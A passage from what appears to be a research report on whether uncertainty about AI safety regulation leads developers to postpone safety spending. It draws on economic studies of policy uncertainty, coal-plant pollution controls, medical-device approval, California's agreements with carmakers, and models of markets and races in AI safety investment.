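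Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017) used patents in 43 countries to compare the effects of policy and of uncertainty about future policy in *What Affects Innovation More: Policy or Policy Uncertainty?* They found that innovation dropped around national elections, but that the policy in place made no difference on average. Koijen, Philipson and Uhlig (2016) found a similar result for American health care, where, according to Baker and colleagues' summary, government-created uncertainty about profits leads firms to do less medical research.

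Atanassov, Julio and Leng found the opposite in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*. Because US states elect governors in different years, they could compare firms in states facing an election with firms in states that were not. Spending on research and development rose with the uncertainty, and rose more when the race was close. This makes sense if firms treat research as a cheap way to prepare for several outcomes, or if they compete to have the next product ready first, but it is hard to explain if they treat research like investment in a factory.

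The studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Spending is an input to research and patents are an output, so a firm could spend more while producing fewer patents, at least for a while. A governor also controls much less than a national government, so a state election may not change a firm's main risks, which for a drug company may include what Medicare will pay. Neither explanation has been shown to account for the difference, and credible studies support opposite predictions about how a safety research team would fare.

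Knowing how policy uncertainty affects a company's total research spending would not show how it affects safety research, because company accounts do not separate research that makes AI models safer from research that makes them more capable. If uncertainty led a developer to race to release a new product and postpone its safety programme until the rules were clearer, its reported research spending could rise while its safety spending fell.

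### Measures of uncertainty about AI

*The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026) adapts the newspaper method to AI. Its AI Uncertainty Index starts with articles that the news database Factiva has tagged as being about AI, from large American, British and other European outlets. An article counts if it contains at least one term from each of three lists. The AI list includes "machine learning", "ChatGPT" and the names of companies such as OpenAI and Nvidia. The economy list includes "job", "wage", "growth" and "productivity", and the uncertainty list includes "unpredictable", "volatile" and "risk".

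The index has no list of policy words, so an article about the risk that ChatGPT will replace office jobs counts even if it never mentions a government. An article about whether a safety law will survive counts only if it also mentions jobs, growth or something similar. The index can still cover regulation. *Why uncertainty about artificial intelligence matters for the economy*, from ESCoE, the British research centre that published the paper, lists how governments may regulate AI among the subjects the index covers. The index also rose sharply after Biden's executive order of October 2023, when reporters wrote about the order's scope, enforcement and cost to business. But two of its other big jumps followed the release of AI models, GPT-4 in March 2023 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and its correlation with the EPU index is only 0.2.

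The effects Reyes estimates also differ from those of ordinary policy uncertainty. *Uncertainty* (Reyes, 2026), a later summary, reports that an unexpected rise in the index lowers hourly earnings by about 0.1%, hours worked by nearly 0.2% and share prices by about 0.3%, while employment and industrial production hardly change. Reyes suggests that workers bargain less successfully when they fear automation, and concludes that firms are not mainly postponing hiring or investment. But the statistical model does not include investment or research spending, so Reyes infers this from wages, hours and output. The conclusion therefore offers little guidance on whether an AI developer would postpone a safety facility.

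Romih, Dajčman and Baruca present an index of AI policy uncertainty in a Slovenian paper, *Na kabelskih novicah temelječ indeks negotovosti umetnointeligenčne politike* ("A cable-news-based index of AI policy uncertainty"). They searched the captions of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC from January 2022 to May 2024 and added up the screen time in which words about AI, policy and uncertainty appeared close together. The monthly total peaked at about 32 minutes in May 2023. A broader version that did not require a policy word reached about 115 minutes.

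The three indices differ mainly in which groups of words they require.

| Index | AI | Economy | Uncertainty | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPU index | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reyes's AI Uncertainty Index | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Romih and colleagues' AI policy index | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The words in each group are very broad, so the bottom row is less suited to studying AI regulation than it looks. "Risk" and "stress" count as uncertainty, and "security" and "ethics" count as policy. A guest who called AI a risk to national security would raise the index without expressing any doubt about what the rules will be. The timing of the peak suggests this happened often. Romih and colleagues note that in May 2023 politicians and the media were warning most about the dangers of AI and calling for regulation. The data also end before Trump revoked Biden's order and before the European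 Union postponed parts of its AI Act, so they exclude the reversals that would be most useful to study. The paper does not compare the index with investment.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses a newer news measure with a similar limitation. It selects articles that contain at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one risk term, so an article can qualify without mentioning a rule. To measure the uncertainty that would make a developer wait, an index would need to count articles about whether particular AI rules will pass, take effect or stay in force. It would also need human readers to check the computer's selections, as Baker and colleagues' index did.

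### What one executive order can show

Researchers can also study AI regulation through share prices, which react within days. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Shen (2025) measured how much listed companies talked about AI on conference calls with financial analysts, using a vocabulary taken from the titles of about 159,000 academic papers. Shen then sorted the companies into five groups and followed their returns after several events, adjusting for movements in the whole market.

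In the ten trading days after Biden's executive order, the group that talked most about AI trailed the group that talked least by 1.84%. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*t* = −2.49), but it shrank when Shen excluded large firms. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the group that talked most about AI led by 1.49%. The two groups did not differ significantly after Trump's election in 2016 or Biden's in 2020, though AI policy was a minor issue in both campaigns.

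Shen attributes the gap after the order to regulation, but a fall in share prices cannot show whether investors were reacting to more uncertainty or to stricter rules. For the hypothetical $100 million rule, an announcement that raises its probability from 10% to 50% increases both the expected cost and the uncertainty. An announcement that raises it from 50% to 100% increases the expected cost again but removes the uncertainty. The share price should fall in both cases. Shen says the order was widely seen as restrictive, which would be enough to explain the fall.

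The role of large firms is also ambiguous. Large companies may have more to lose from unpredictable regulation, as Shen argues, but investors could also have expected the order to demand more of them because its reporting duties applied to developers of the largest models.

Options prices might help separate the two explanations. If the order mainly made rules stricter, share prices should fall while the volatility that traders expect stays the same or declines. If it mainly created uncertainty, expected volatility should rise, as Baker and colleagues found for financial firms. Trump's revocation of the order in January 2025 seems like a natural second test because it removed the same duties, but DeepSeek-R1 came out that month and sent the shares of Nvidia and other technology firms down sharply.

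The result is also only indirect evidence about safety spending. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2023, and a firm that often mentions AI to analysts may only buy AI, not develop it. A lower share price can make it more expensive to raise money for any project, but the study does not show that any company cut its safety budget.

### Is uncertainty worse for innovation than regulation?

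In their April 2026 commentary for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen call the harm from regulatory uncertainty one of the "clearest and most consistent findings" in this field, and describe the effects of regulation itself as mixed. The patent study by Bhattacharya and colleagues supports this view, because it compares policy with policy uncertainty directly and finds harm only from the uncertainty. The medical-device research cited in the commentary also supports it. The company that brings the first device of a new kind to American regulators spends about a third longer in the approval process than later entrants, and the delay is shorter when regulators publish objective guidance.

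"Consistent" is still too strong. The commentary omits the finding that research spending rises before close elections for governor, and the evidence that weak economies explain much of the link between uncertainty and investment. One of the studies it relies on is about uncertainty over monetary policy, which affects firms through interest rates and credit and has little to do with whether a regulator will reverse its decisions. The device study measures how long approval takes, so it shows the benefit of clear instructions more than the harm from expected reversals.

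The commentary also holds studies of regulation to a stricter standard than studies of uncertainty. It warns that studies of European privacy law can mistake economic and political changes for the effects of regulation, and that patents and research budgets are imperfect measures of innovation. Both warnings are sound, but they apply equally to studies of uncertainty. Akey and colleagues raised essentially the first objection against the EPU index.

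Regulation itself may also have more consistent costs than the commentary suggests. In *Measuring the Cost of Regulation*, Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang (2026) used the text of earnings calls to estimate each company's exposure to regulation. Sales and assets grew more slowly at more exposed companies, and profits were lower, though most of these effects were weaker at larger firms. Executives probably talk more about regulation when they are unsure what it will require, so some of this cost may come from uncertainty.

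A fair comparison would need separate measures of how strict rules are and how predictable they are. A partial measure of strictness now exists. *Quantifying deregulation and its economic effects*, by Iacoviello and a co-author, uses AI to classify American newspaper articles from 1960 to 2025 by whether they discuss deregulation or increased regulation, and by whether the change has only been proposed or has become law. Economists could combine such an index with a measure of uncertainty about the same rules to study whether firms invest less when rules tighten, when rules become harder to predict, or both.

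For AI safety, the comparison also needs a different outcome measure. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point out that research spending may reflect compliance costs rather than creativity. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, but when a rule requires safety work, compliance costs include the spending the rule is meant to produce. A strict and predictable law could slow product releases and still lead developers to spend more on safety. Studies of equipment that firms buy mainly because of regulation, such as pollution controls, are therefore more relevant than studies of patents.

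## What happened to protective investment in other industries when rules might be struck down?

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of a coal-fired power station. The power company pays for it, but most of the benefit goes to people downwind, so the company has little reason to buy one unless a rule requires it or makes pollution expensive. Much AI safety spending is similar. When a developer tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, most of the people it protects are not its customers. Investment in scrubbers is therefore a better guide than investment in ordinary factories to how a developer might behave when a court or a new government could remove a safety rule, because an ordinary factory earns money whether or not an environmental rule survives.

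### Coal plants waiting for a court

In May 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to reduce pollution from power plants in 28 eastern states. Coal plants already needed a tradable permit for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. From 2010, plants covered by the new rule would need two permits per ton. Permits issued before 2010 would still cover a full ton, so a plant that cut emissions early could save permits to use or sell later.

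Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area the rule covered, went to court to be excluded, arguing that their pollution did little to harm the air in other states. Their plants therefore had more reason than others to doubt that the rule would apply to them. *Waiting for the Courts* (Dorsey, 2019) compares how plants in these three states and in the other covered states changed after the rule was announced. Plants in the three states made fewer investments in expensive pollution controls and reduced pollution by 13% less on average.

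An earlier draft, Dorsey's *Waiting on the Courts* (April 2017), reports that among coal units with no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009. Many plants bought permits instead. Some also seem to have switched to lower-sulphur coal, which costs more to burn but requires little new equipment, though the evidence for this switch is weaker. A firm that saw value in waiting would make these substitutions, because it can stop buying permits or cleaner coal at any time but cannot return a scrubber.

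In December 2008 the court excluded Minnesota from the rule but kept Florida and Texas in it. Units in Florida and Texas were more likely than those in other covered states to add scrubbers in 2010. Scrubbers take one to two years to install, so the timing is consistent with orders placed after the ruling. None of the nine Minnesota units without scrubbers added one in the next two years.

Plants in the three states cut less even when Dorsey matched each unit with others of similar age and emissions. Matching was important because these plants started out cleaner, which might have explained the gap. About 40% of their units already had scrubbers in 2004, compared with 15% in the other covered states. The gap also appeared within companies that ran plants in both groups of states, so it probably wasn't due to managers in Florida or Texas who disliked environmental rules. The plants had not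 lagged behind under an earlier sulphur programme either. With only three states in the group, some local cause remains possible.

It is harder to say how much of the delay came from uncertainty itself. As with the hypothetical safety facility, the lawsuit lowered the expected benefit of investing and also gave plants a reason to wait. The burst of installations after the ruling fits either explanation. Dorsey points out that policy uncertainty in practice is usually a change in the chance that a fixed rule will apply. The study therefore measures the combined effect of a legal challenge, and an AI developer would face the same combination if someone sued to overturn a safety law.

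Plants were less inclined to delay where a state regulator set their electricity prices than where they sold power at market prices. A plant with regulated prices can often add the cost of a scrubber to its customers' bills, so it has less to lose if the rule is struck down. No regulator sets AI developers' prices, so they are more like the plants that sold at market prices.

The published study puts the added cost of compliance at $124 million, half the $252 million in the April 2017 draft and about a third of the $386 million in Dorsey's January 2017 draft. It is therefore much more certain that there was an added cost than how large it was. In the April calculation, plants in Florida and Texas spent $333 million on permits they could have avoided buying by cutting emissions sooner, while Minnesota's plants saved $81 million by not building scrubbers they turned out not to need. If the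 court had excluded all three states, waiting would have saved money in all of them.

The court let the rule stand only while the EPA fixed it, and in 2011 the agency announced a replacement. The new programme did not accept the old permits, which contributed to the collapse in their price. Plants that had cut pollution early to save permits probably lost some of the reward they had expected.

### When earlier certainty means more pollution

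A study of a later rule complicates the obvious lesson that courts should rule faster so that firms can install protection sooner. In 2012 the EPA finalised the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which most coal plants had until 2016 to meet. Courts had already struck down an earlier mercury rule in 2008, and several states challenged the new one. In 2015 the Supreme Court told the EPA to justify the rule better but left it in force.

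*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2025) estimates how likely the owners of coal generators thought it was, during those years, that the federal mercury rule would take effect. Nobody recorded these beliefs, so the paper infers them from whether each owner installed controls, closed the generator, or kept running it and waited each year. Some states had their own mercury standards, which faced few serious court challenges, so owners there could be fairly sure that officials would enforce them. If owners who faced only the federal rule waited longer to install controls or close than similar owners under state standards, the paper infers that they doubted the federal rule would take effect.

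The sample contains 310 generators whose owners sold power at market prices, 93 of them under state standards and 217 under the federal rule. The model allows for differences in fuel prices, generator size and the cost of meeting each standard. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that owners saw a 100% chance of enforcement in 2012, 74% in 2013, 43% in 2014, the year the Supreme Court took the case, and almost 100% in 2015. The 43% figure has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 8% to 78%. They also advise caution about the 2012 figure, because the model assumes that owners under state standards had no doubt about enforcement, even in the year a standard was announced.

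They then used the model to simulate what would have happened if owners had learned in 2012, rather than 2016, whether the rule would take effect. The chance of enforcement in both versions was 79%, the average of the four yearly estimates. Only the timing of the answer differed, so this comparison, unlike Dorsey's, separates the effect of uncertainty from that of strictness, although it relies on a simulation.

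An early answer would have raised the generators' profits by $1.39 billion, mostly because owners would have spent less on controls they did not need and on closing generators they could have kept. But it would also have increased sulphur dioxide pollution by 6.6% over 30 years, causing $0.652 billion to $1.776 billion in harm, so society as a whole might have gained or lost.

An early court decision would have raised pollution by keeping more plants open. Gowrisankaran and colleagues give the example of a plant that must decide before the court rules whether to close permanently. To stay open under the rule, the plant would need controls costing $200 million. There is a 50% chance that the court will uphold the rule, so the expected cost of controls is $100 million. The last row of the table extends their example to a more profitable plant.

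| Plant's future profits without the rule | If the court rules after the plant decides | If the court rules first |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Closes | 50% chance of closing |
| $150 million | Stays open | 50% chance of closing |
| $250 million | Stays open | Stays open |

The $50 million plant closes if it has to decide before the ruling, because its profits would not cover the expected cost of controls. An early ruling gives it an even chance of staying open, in which case it keeps polluting. An early ruling has the opposite effect on the $150 million plant, which would risk staying open under uncertainty but would close if the ruling went against it.

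From 2012 to 2016, natural gas was cheap, coal plants earned little, and many were in a position like that of the $50 million plant. Of the 217 generators under the federal rule, 69 closed and only 14 installed controls in the four years before enforcement. Uncertainty pushed some weak plants to close, which reduced pollution. But according to the same model, if plants had been unlikely to close, resolving the uncertainty early would have reduced pollution.

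This also explains how the two coal studies can both be right. In the years Dorsey studied, coal plants ran close to full capacity, so owners mainly chose between a scrubber and a cheaper way to comply. Uncertainty delayed the scrubbers, and pollution stayed higher. The effect on the public therefore depends on which irreversible step a firm is considering, because uncertainty does harm when it postpones protection but can do some good when it leads a firm to shut down a dangerous activity.

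### Funding and research for cleaner technology

Court cases allow clean comparisons, but each covers only one rule. In *Does Environmental Policy Uncertainty Hinder Investments Towards a Low-Carbon Economy?*, Noailly, Nowzohour and van den Heuvel (2022) studied American environmental policy as a whole from 1990 to 2019. They trained a computer to identify articles about rising policy uncertainty among 80,045 newspaper articles on environmental policy, and used the monthly share of such articles as an index. Because the index is a share, it does not rise merely because newspapers write more about environmental policy.

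When the index rose, new companies in clean technology were less likely to receive venture capital, and share prices became more volatile at firms that earned more of their revenue from green products. The index is fairly rough, since in tests 44% of the articles the computer selected were ones human readers had not judged relevant. The result is also a correlation, but it suggests that doubts about a rule can affect the companies that supply protection as well as those that must buy it, because investors are reluctant to finance a supplier whose customers may soon have no reason to buy.

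Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, tried harder to separate cause from correlation. They used 146 events that changed uncertainty for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, according to Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* (2026). Uncertainty rose in 2009, when Congress took up a bill to cap carbon emissions, and in 2017, when the United States announced it would leave the Paris climate agreement. The first pointed towards stricter rules and the second towards looser ones, so comparing such events helps separate the effects of uncertainty from those of strictness. When uncertainty rose, investment and research spending fell, and they fell more at firms more exposed to climate change. Greenhouse gas emissions fell too, mainly because the economy produced less.

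*Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, by Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, found a similar effect on research by Chinese firms. Weather affects air pollution, which in turn affects how local governments hand out green subsidies, so the study compared cities by how unpredictable the weather made their subsidies. Where subsidies were less predictable, firms spent less on green research, employed fewer researchers and applied for fewer green patents. Research in general may rise before a close election, as Atanassov and colleagues found, but research that is profitable only if a particular policy continues seems to fall under uncertainty, as investment in factories does.

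*Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) also looks at close elections. Firms that had trouble raising money were less likely than other firms to invest in pollution controls and more likely to release toxic pollutants, and both differences widened around close elections for governor. Uncertainty may therefore harm protective spending more when firms are short of cash, though the study does not show that well-funded firms cut back.

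Not all the evidence shows that uncertainty delays protective investment. Brooke Wang finds that American polluters responded to climate policy uncertainty by adopting more pollution controls, and that toxic emissions fell for reasons other than lower production. In the same periods, polluting firms were more likely to face EPA penalties and enforcement, so some may have acted because officials had become stricter rather than because policy had become harder to predict. Even so, the result suggests that firms do not always wait, since a greater risk of punishment gives them a reason to act sooner.

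### Being first when the regulator's demands are unclear

Coal plant owners knew what a scrubber had to do but not whether they would need one. Makers of new medical devices know they need approval, but the first company to submit a new kind of device may not know what evidence the regulator wants. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, the device study that the Brookings commentary cites, Stern (2017) finds that the first entrant spends 7.2 months longer in the approval process than later entrants, and estimates that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total spent on bringing a high-risk device to market.

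The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, so Stern's evidence suggests that unclear requirements matter more than regulators' difficulty in understanding new science. Unclear requirements also seem to influence which firms enter the market first. According to Smith School of Business's account of the study, firms short of money made up a 25% to 52% smaller share of first entrants than of later ones.

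A company in this position has a reason to wait even if it is sure the rule will last, because it can copy the application of whoever goes first. The independent audits that Illinois will require of frontier developers could create a similar incentive. The first developer audited may have to work out with its auditor what counts as adequate evidence, and its rivals could then reuse the answer. The comparison is loose because regulators can keep a device off the market until they approve it, so a device maker loses sales while it waits. An AI developer can keep selling its models while it puts off a voluntary audit.

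### The carmakers' agreement with California

Some companies have tried to replace an unstable rule with a contract. California can set stricter vehicle-emission rules than the federal government if the EPA grants it a waiver. In July 2019, as the first Trump administration prepared to weaken federal standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep reducing their cars' greenhouse gas emissions. A carmakers' trade group told Local News Matters (2019) that long court battles were a major worry for an industry with long production cycles. The California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars* announces the final contracts with these four companies and Volvo and lists certainty for investment among the contracts' purposes.

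The agreements have lasted through two further reversals. The Biden administration restored California's waiver in 2022, and the five companies went to court to defend it, according to *ICYMI* (California Governor's Office, 2022). In June 2025 Trump signed congressional resolutions cancelling it again. Two months later the contracts still bound the five companies and Stellantis, which had joined in 2024, according to *Six Automakers Still Bound By California Emission Laws* (Reynolds, 2025). Volvo and Stellantis confirmed they were complying, while the others did not comment. The greenhouse gas terms run to the 2026 model year, and Stellantis also has electric-vehicle commitments to 2030.

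The contracts may have changed the companies' behaviour less than the contracts' survival suggests. They required emissions to fall by 3.7% a year instead of the 4.7% in California's original plan, and Reynolds cites analysts who thought complying would cost little. The regulator described the terms as consistent with the companies' existing production plans. IVN's *Five Automakers Finalize Deal with California to Clean Up Car Emissions* notes that General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler (later part of Stellantis) sided with the federal government. The companies that signed were probably those that already expected to build cleaner cars.

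A similar agreement with truckmakers fared worse. In 2023 they promised California that they would meet its emission standards even if the state lost the authority to impose them. In August 2025 the Justice Department told them to stop complying, according to Transport Topics, and four of them sued to get out of the agreement. On 31 October a federal judge stopped California from enforcing it while the case continued (Nieves, 2025, *Federal judge blocks Calif. from enforcing zero-emission truck sales deal*). A contract can outlast the rule it replaces, but it may not hold if the companies want to leave and the federal government supports them.

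Companies can also lose heavily when they invest early in factories or vehicle designs that depend partly on government support. Carmakers wrote down the value of their electric-vehicle investments by $55 billion between Trump's election and February 2026, according to Reuters' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle* (2026). Weak demand and the end of federal subsidies probably explain much of this loss, so the figure does not measure the cost of uncertainty.

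Yet many carmakers still follow California's newer rules even though the state cannot currently enforce them. California is suing to restore its authority and has warned that, if it wins, it may penalise companies that did not comply in the meantime. In the formula for when to build, this threat raises *D*, the cost of delay. The companies also have reason to doubt that the rollback will outlast the Trump administration, and in September 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked another attempt to undo California's waivers (Beamer, 2026, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*). Uncertainty about whether a repeal will last can therefore sustain some of the protective investment that uncertainty about the rule itself discourages.

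### How far the comparison holds for AI

AI technology changes much faster than coal plants do. The average coal unit in Dorsey's data was 37 years old, so a plant that waited three years for a court ruling lost only a small part of its working life. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time. If it postponed a protective measure until the ruling, all of those models would lack it, and the measure might no longer suit its newer models. A developer might also be less willing to build safety measures early, since new technology could make them obsolete even if the court upheld the rule.

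Dorsey could compare 81 coal units in the three states with 880 in the other covered states, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Most of them face the same laws at the same time, so there is no large group of similar companies that a lawsuit leaves unaffected. With so few companies, one company's change of leadership could outweigh any effect of the law. A single coal plant was also too small to affect the permit market and could treat the rule's fate as outside its control, but a large AI developer can lobby for or against a rule, and its own spending may influence whether legislators think the rule is practical.

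The coal studies also depend on a kind of measurement that does not exist for AI. Monitors in power-station chimneys report sulphur dioxide emissions to the EPA every hour, in the same units at every plant. No instrument measures how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and developers do not all run the same tests. If researchers found that a developer had postponed a safety programme, they could not calculate the added risk the way Gowrisankaran and colleagues calculated the added pollution. For the same reason, a developer cannot comply by buying a permit from a safer rival, as the coal plants did while they waited.

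Safety spending may also bring a developer more private benefit than a scrubber brings a power company. Securing model weights against theft protects the company's most valuable product, and would still do so if a court struck down every AI safety law. In the earlier formula, this investment has a high *V* (its value after repeal), so the developer has less reason to wait. Testing a model for biological-weapons risk is more like installing a scrubber, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

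The results on plant closures are the hardest to apply to AI. Uncertainty reduced pollution in the mercury case because weak plants shut down permanently. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer that abandoned a dangerous model, or stopped building frontier models, because it feared a strict rule. If developers would rather keep releasing models and delay safety investment, they would be more like the coal plants in Florida and Texas, which kept running without scrubbers until the court ruled.

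## Which kinds of AI safety work would a developer postpone?

A developer that doubts whether a safety law will last still has good reason to guard its model weights, but much less reason to build software that fills in one state's incident form. Uncertainty could therefore affect which safety work a developer does, as well as how much. Nobody has tested this at AI companies, so the classification below is inferred from theory about when firms delay investment and from industries such as coal power.

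### Sorting safety work by what a repeal would cost

The waiting formula compares the loss from delaying safety work with the loss that repeal of the rule would cause, multiplied by the chance of repeal. Whether a developer postpones a piece of work therefore depends on four things: how much the developer would lose by delaying, how much of the spending could not be recovered, how much the work would be worth without the rule, and how closely it follows the rule's current wording.

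Suppose a rule has an even chance of repeal. A security upgrade costs $100 million and would be worth $90 million without the rule. A reporting system costs $10 million and would be worth $1 million without it. Building the upgrade now is justified only if delaying it would cost at least $5 million, or 5% of its price. For the reporting system, the threshold is $4.5 million, or 45% of its price.

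The ratings in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Safety work | Sunk cost | Worth without the rule | Tied to the rule's wording | Cost of delay | Likely response to doubt about the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | High | High | Low | High | Continues |
| Alignment research | High, but spent gradually | Medium to high | Low | High | Mostly continues |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Medium | Low to medium | Medium | Medium | Basic tests continue, others wait |
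| Standing contracts with outside auditors | Low if the developer can cancel | Medium | Medium | Low before audits are compulsory | Short contracts go ahead, long ones wait |
| Rule-specific reporting systems | Medium | Low | High | Low before the duty begins | Waits |
| Reserved computing power | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Goes ahead, but is easy to cut |

The case against postponing safety work is strongest for securing model weights, partly because a theft cannot be undone. The case is weaker for the most expensive protection, such as defences against a foreign intelligence agency. If the thief used the model to attack other people, the developer would bear only part of the harm, so it might postpone those defences until a rule required them.

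Developers also seem fairly unlikely to postpone alignment research, because they pay for it year by year. A developer that spends $50 million a year on a ten-year programme and expects a court ruling in twelve months risks $50 million by starting before the ruling, rather than the full $500 million. The research takes years to produce results, which is another reason not to wait. Few rules require it, so a repeal would probably affect its funding less than a loss of interest among customers or staff would.

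Developers are most likely to postpone reporting systems. A developer could build the monitoring that detects incidents first, since it is useful under any law, and leave the forms, deadlines and definitions that a particular statute prescribes until shortly before the duty begins. The California, New York and Illinois laws are also similar, which reduces the risk of wasted work because a system built for one state would largely serve the others. If each law independently had an even chance of repeal, the chance of losing all three would be one in eight. But federal preemption could remove all three at once, so a developer worried about preemption has more reason to wait than one worried about repeal in any single state.

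The theory gives a developer little reason either to delay hiring outside auditors or to hurry. The developer can cancel a short contract if the rules change, but until audits are compulsory it also loses little by waiting, and it may save some effort by letting a rival go first. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The pilot began more than a year before the Illinois audit requirement takes effect. The theory would suggest a small trial for a developer unsure what future auditors must examine, though companies run pilots for many other reasons.

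A developer has almost no reason to wait for a court ruling before reserving computing power for safety research, because it can easily return the chips to other uses. It can also take them back when a rival releases a better model, so the safety work may not last. A ten-year pledge of computing power would be much harder to reverse, and the developer would have more reason to hesitate before making it. Chips reserved for safety must be diverted from either customers or capability research, and Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

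### Will customers pay for safety?

The ratings of what each kind of work would be worth without the rule depend on who would still want it. Three recent economic models each provide part of the answer. None includes a chance that a rule will be repealed, but we can work out roughly what adding one would change.

Customers are the obvious source of demand for safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. The businesses then negotiate their fees, decide how much safety training to add, and compete for sales. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. More training data makes such accidents rarer.

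In this model, competition leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The developer, by contrast, may invest too little, because its training benefits every customer but it recovers only part of that benefit in fees.

The result depends on accidents that hurt the customer's own business, and Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency will pay for accurate booking advice but has little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. Customer demand therefore supports alignment research on reliability much better than it supports tests for dangerous capabilities.

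Tsoy's formula for the amount of safety data that a business wants, *N*, shows how a possible repeal would affect it:

*N* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *b* is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce, *A* is how strongly the business's profit depends on its costs, *λ* is the price of one piece of data, and *β* is how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates. If *β* is 1, *N* is proportional to the square root of *b*. Suppose half of *b* consists of fines under a rule that may be repealed. A repeal would halve *b* and reduce *N* to about 71% of its previous level. The business would want that 71% of the data whether or not the rule was repealed, so it can buy that much at once, and only the other 29% is worth postponing.

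The developer's own safety training may be less exposed than this. As long as its customers do some safety training themselves, the developer earns money by saving them part of the expense, and in Tsoy's solution its best level of training does not depend on the size of the fines. A repeal would reduce the customers' training first, and the developer's only once the customers had stopped doing any.

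### When a rule shifts the work to someone else

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) also study a developer and the businesses that adapt its model, but they ask which of them a safety rule should cover. The developer first chooses how capable and how safe to make the model. A specialist, such as a company serving hospitals, then improves it, and the two share the revenue. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

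A weak rule that covers only the specialist can make the final product less safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any rule the developer would bring safety to 6 and the specialist would raise it to 10. If the developer stopped at 4, the specialist would raise it only to 8, and the developer would lose revenue because the product was worse. If a regulator then requires the specialist to reach 9, the developer can stop at 4, knowing that the specialist must still reach 9, and the product ends at 9 instead of 10.

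Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever investment costs are quadratic, the market would support some investment in both safety and performance without regulation, and safety and performance do not interfere with each other too much. It happens only when the required minimum is no higher than the level the market would have reached anyway. A rule that covers only the developer never has this effect. Suitable minimums for both the developer and the specialist can raise safety and leave both better off, because the developer can invest more knowing that the specialist must also contribute.

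Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy does not find that weak rules backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to their use of quadratic costs and their omission of competition and bargaining between the businesses. The cost assumption probably matters a great deal. In Tsoy's model, each extra piece of training data costs the same, so a business makes up any shortfall left by the developer in full, with or without a rule. With quadratic costs, each further improvement is more expensive than the last, and the specialist makes up only part of the shortfall unless a rule forces it to do more. Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the type of safety work. Buying more examples of rude requests for a chatbot to refuse may cost about the same each time, but fixing a deep flaw in someone else's model is likely to get harder and harder.

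An unexpected repeal could make the backfiring case worse. If the developer stops at 4 because it expects the specialist to reach 9, and a court strikes down the rule before the specialist has done its work, the product ends at 8, which is worse than with the rule in place or with no rule at all. A developer that saw the repeal coming would have less reason to cut corners, since it could not rely on the specialist to fix the problem.

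Uncertainty would also shrink the benefit of covering both companies. A developer that invests more because the specialist must contribute can't count on that contribution if the specialist's duty has only a 50% chance of surviving. Laufer and colleagues mention Colorado's AI Act among laws that try to divide responsibility between developers and the businesses that deploy their systems. Colorado replaced that law before it took effect, so neither side could safely have planned around the other's duties.

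### A race changes what is sunk

Customers may want safer products, but they also want the most capable ones, and a developer may think being first is worth more than its current sales. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

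If the industry's resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good on average. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. This can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, but makes it less safe when there are many.

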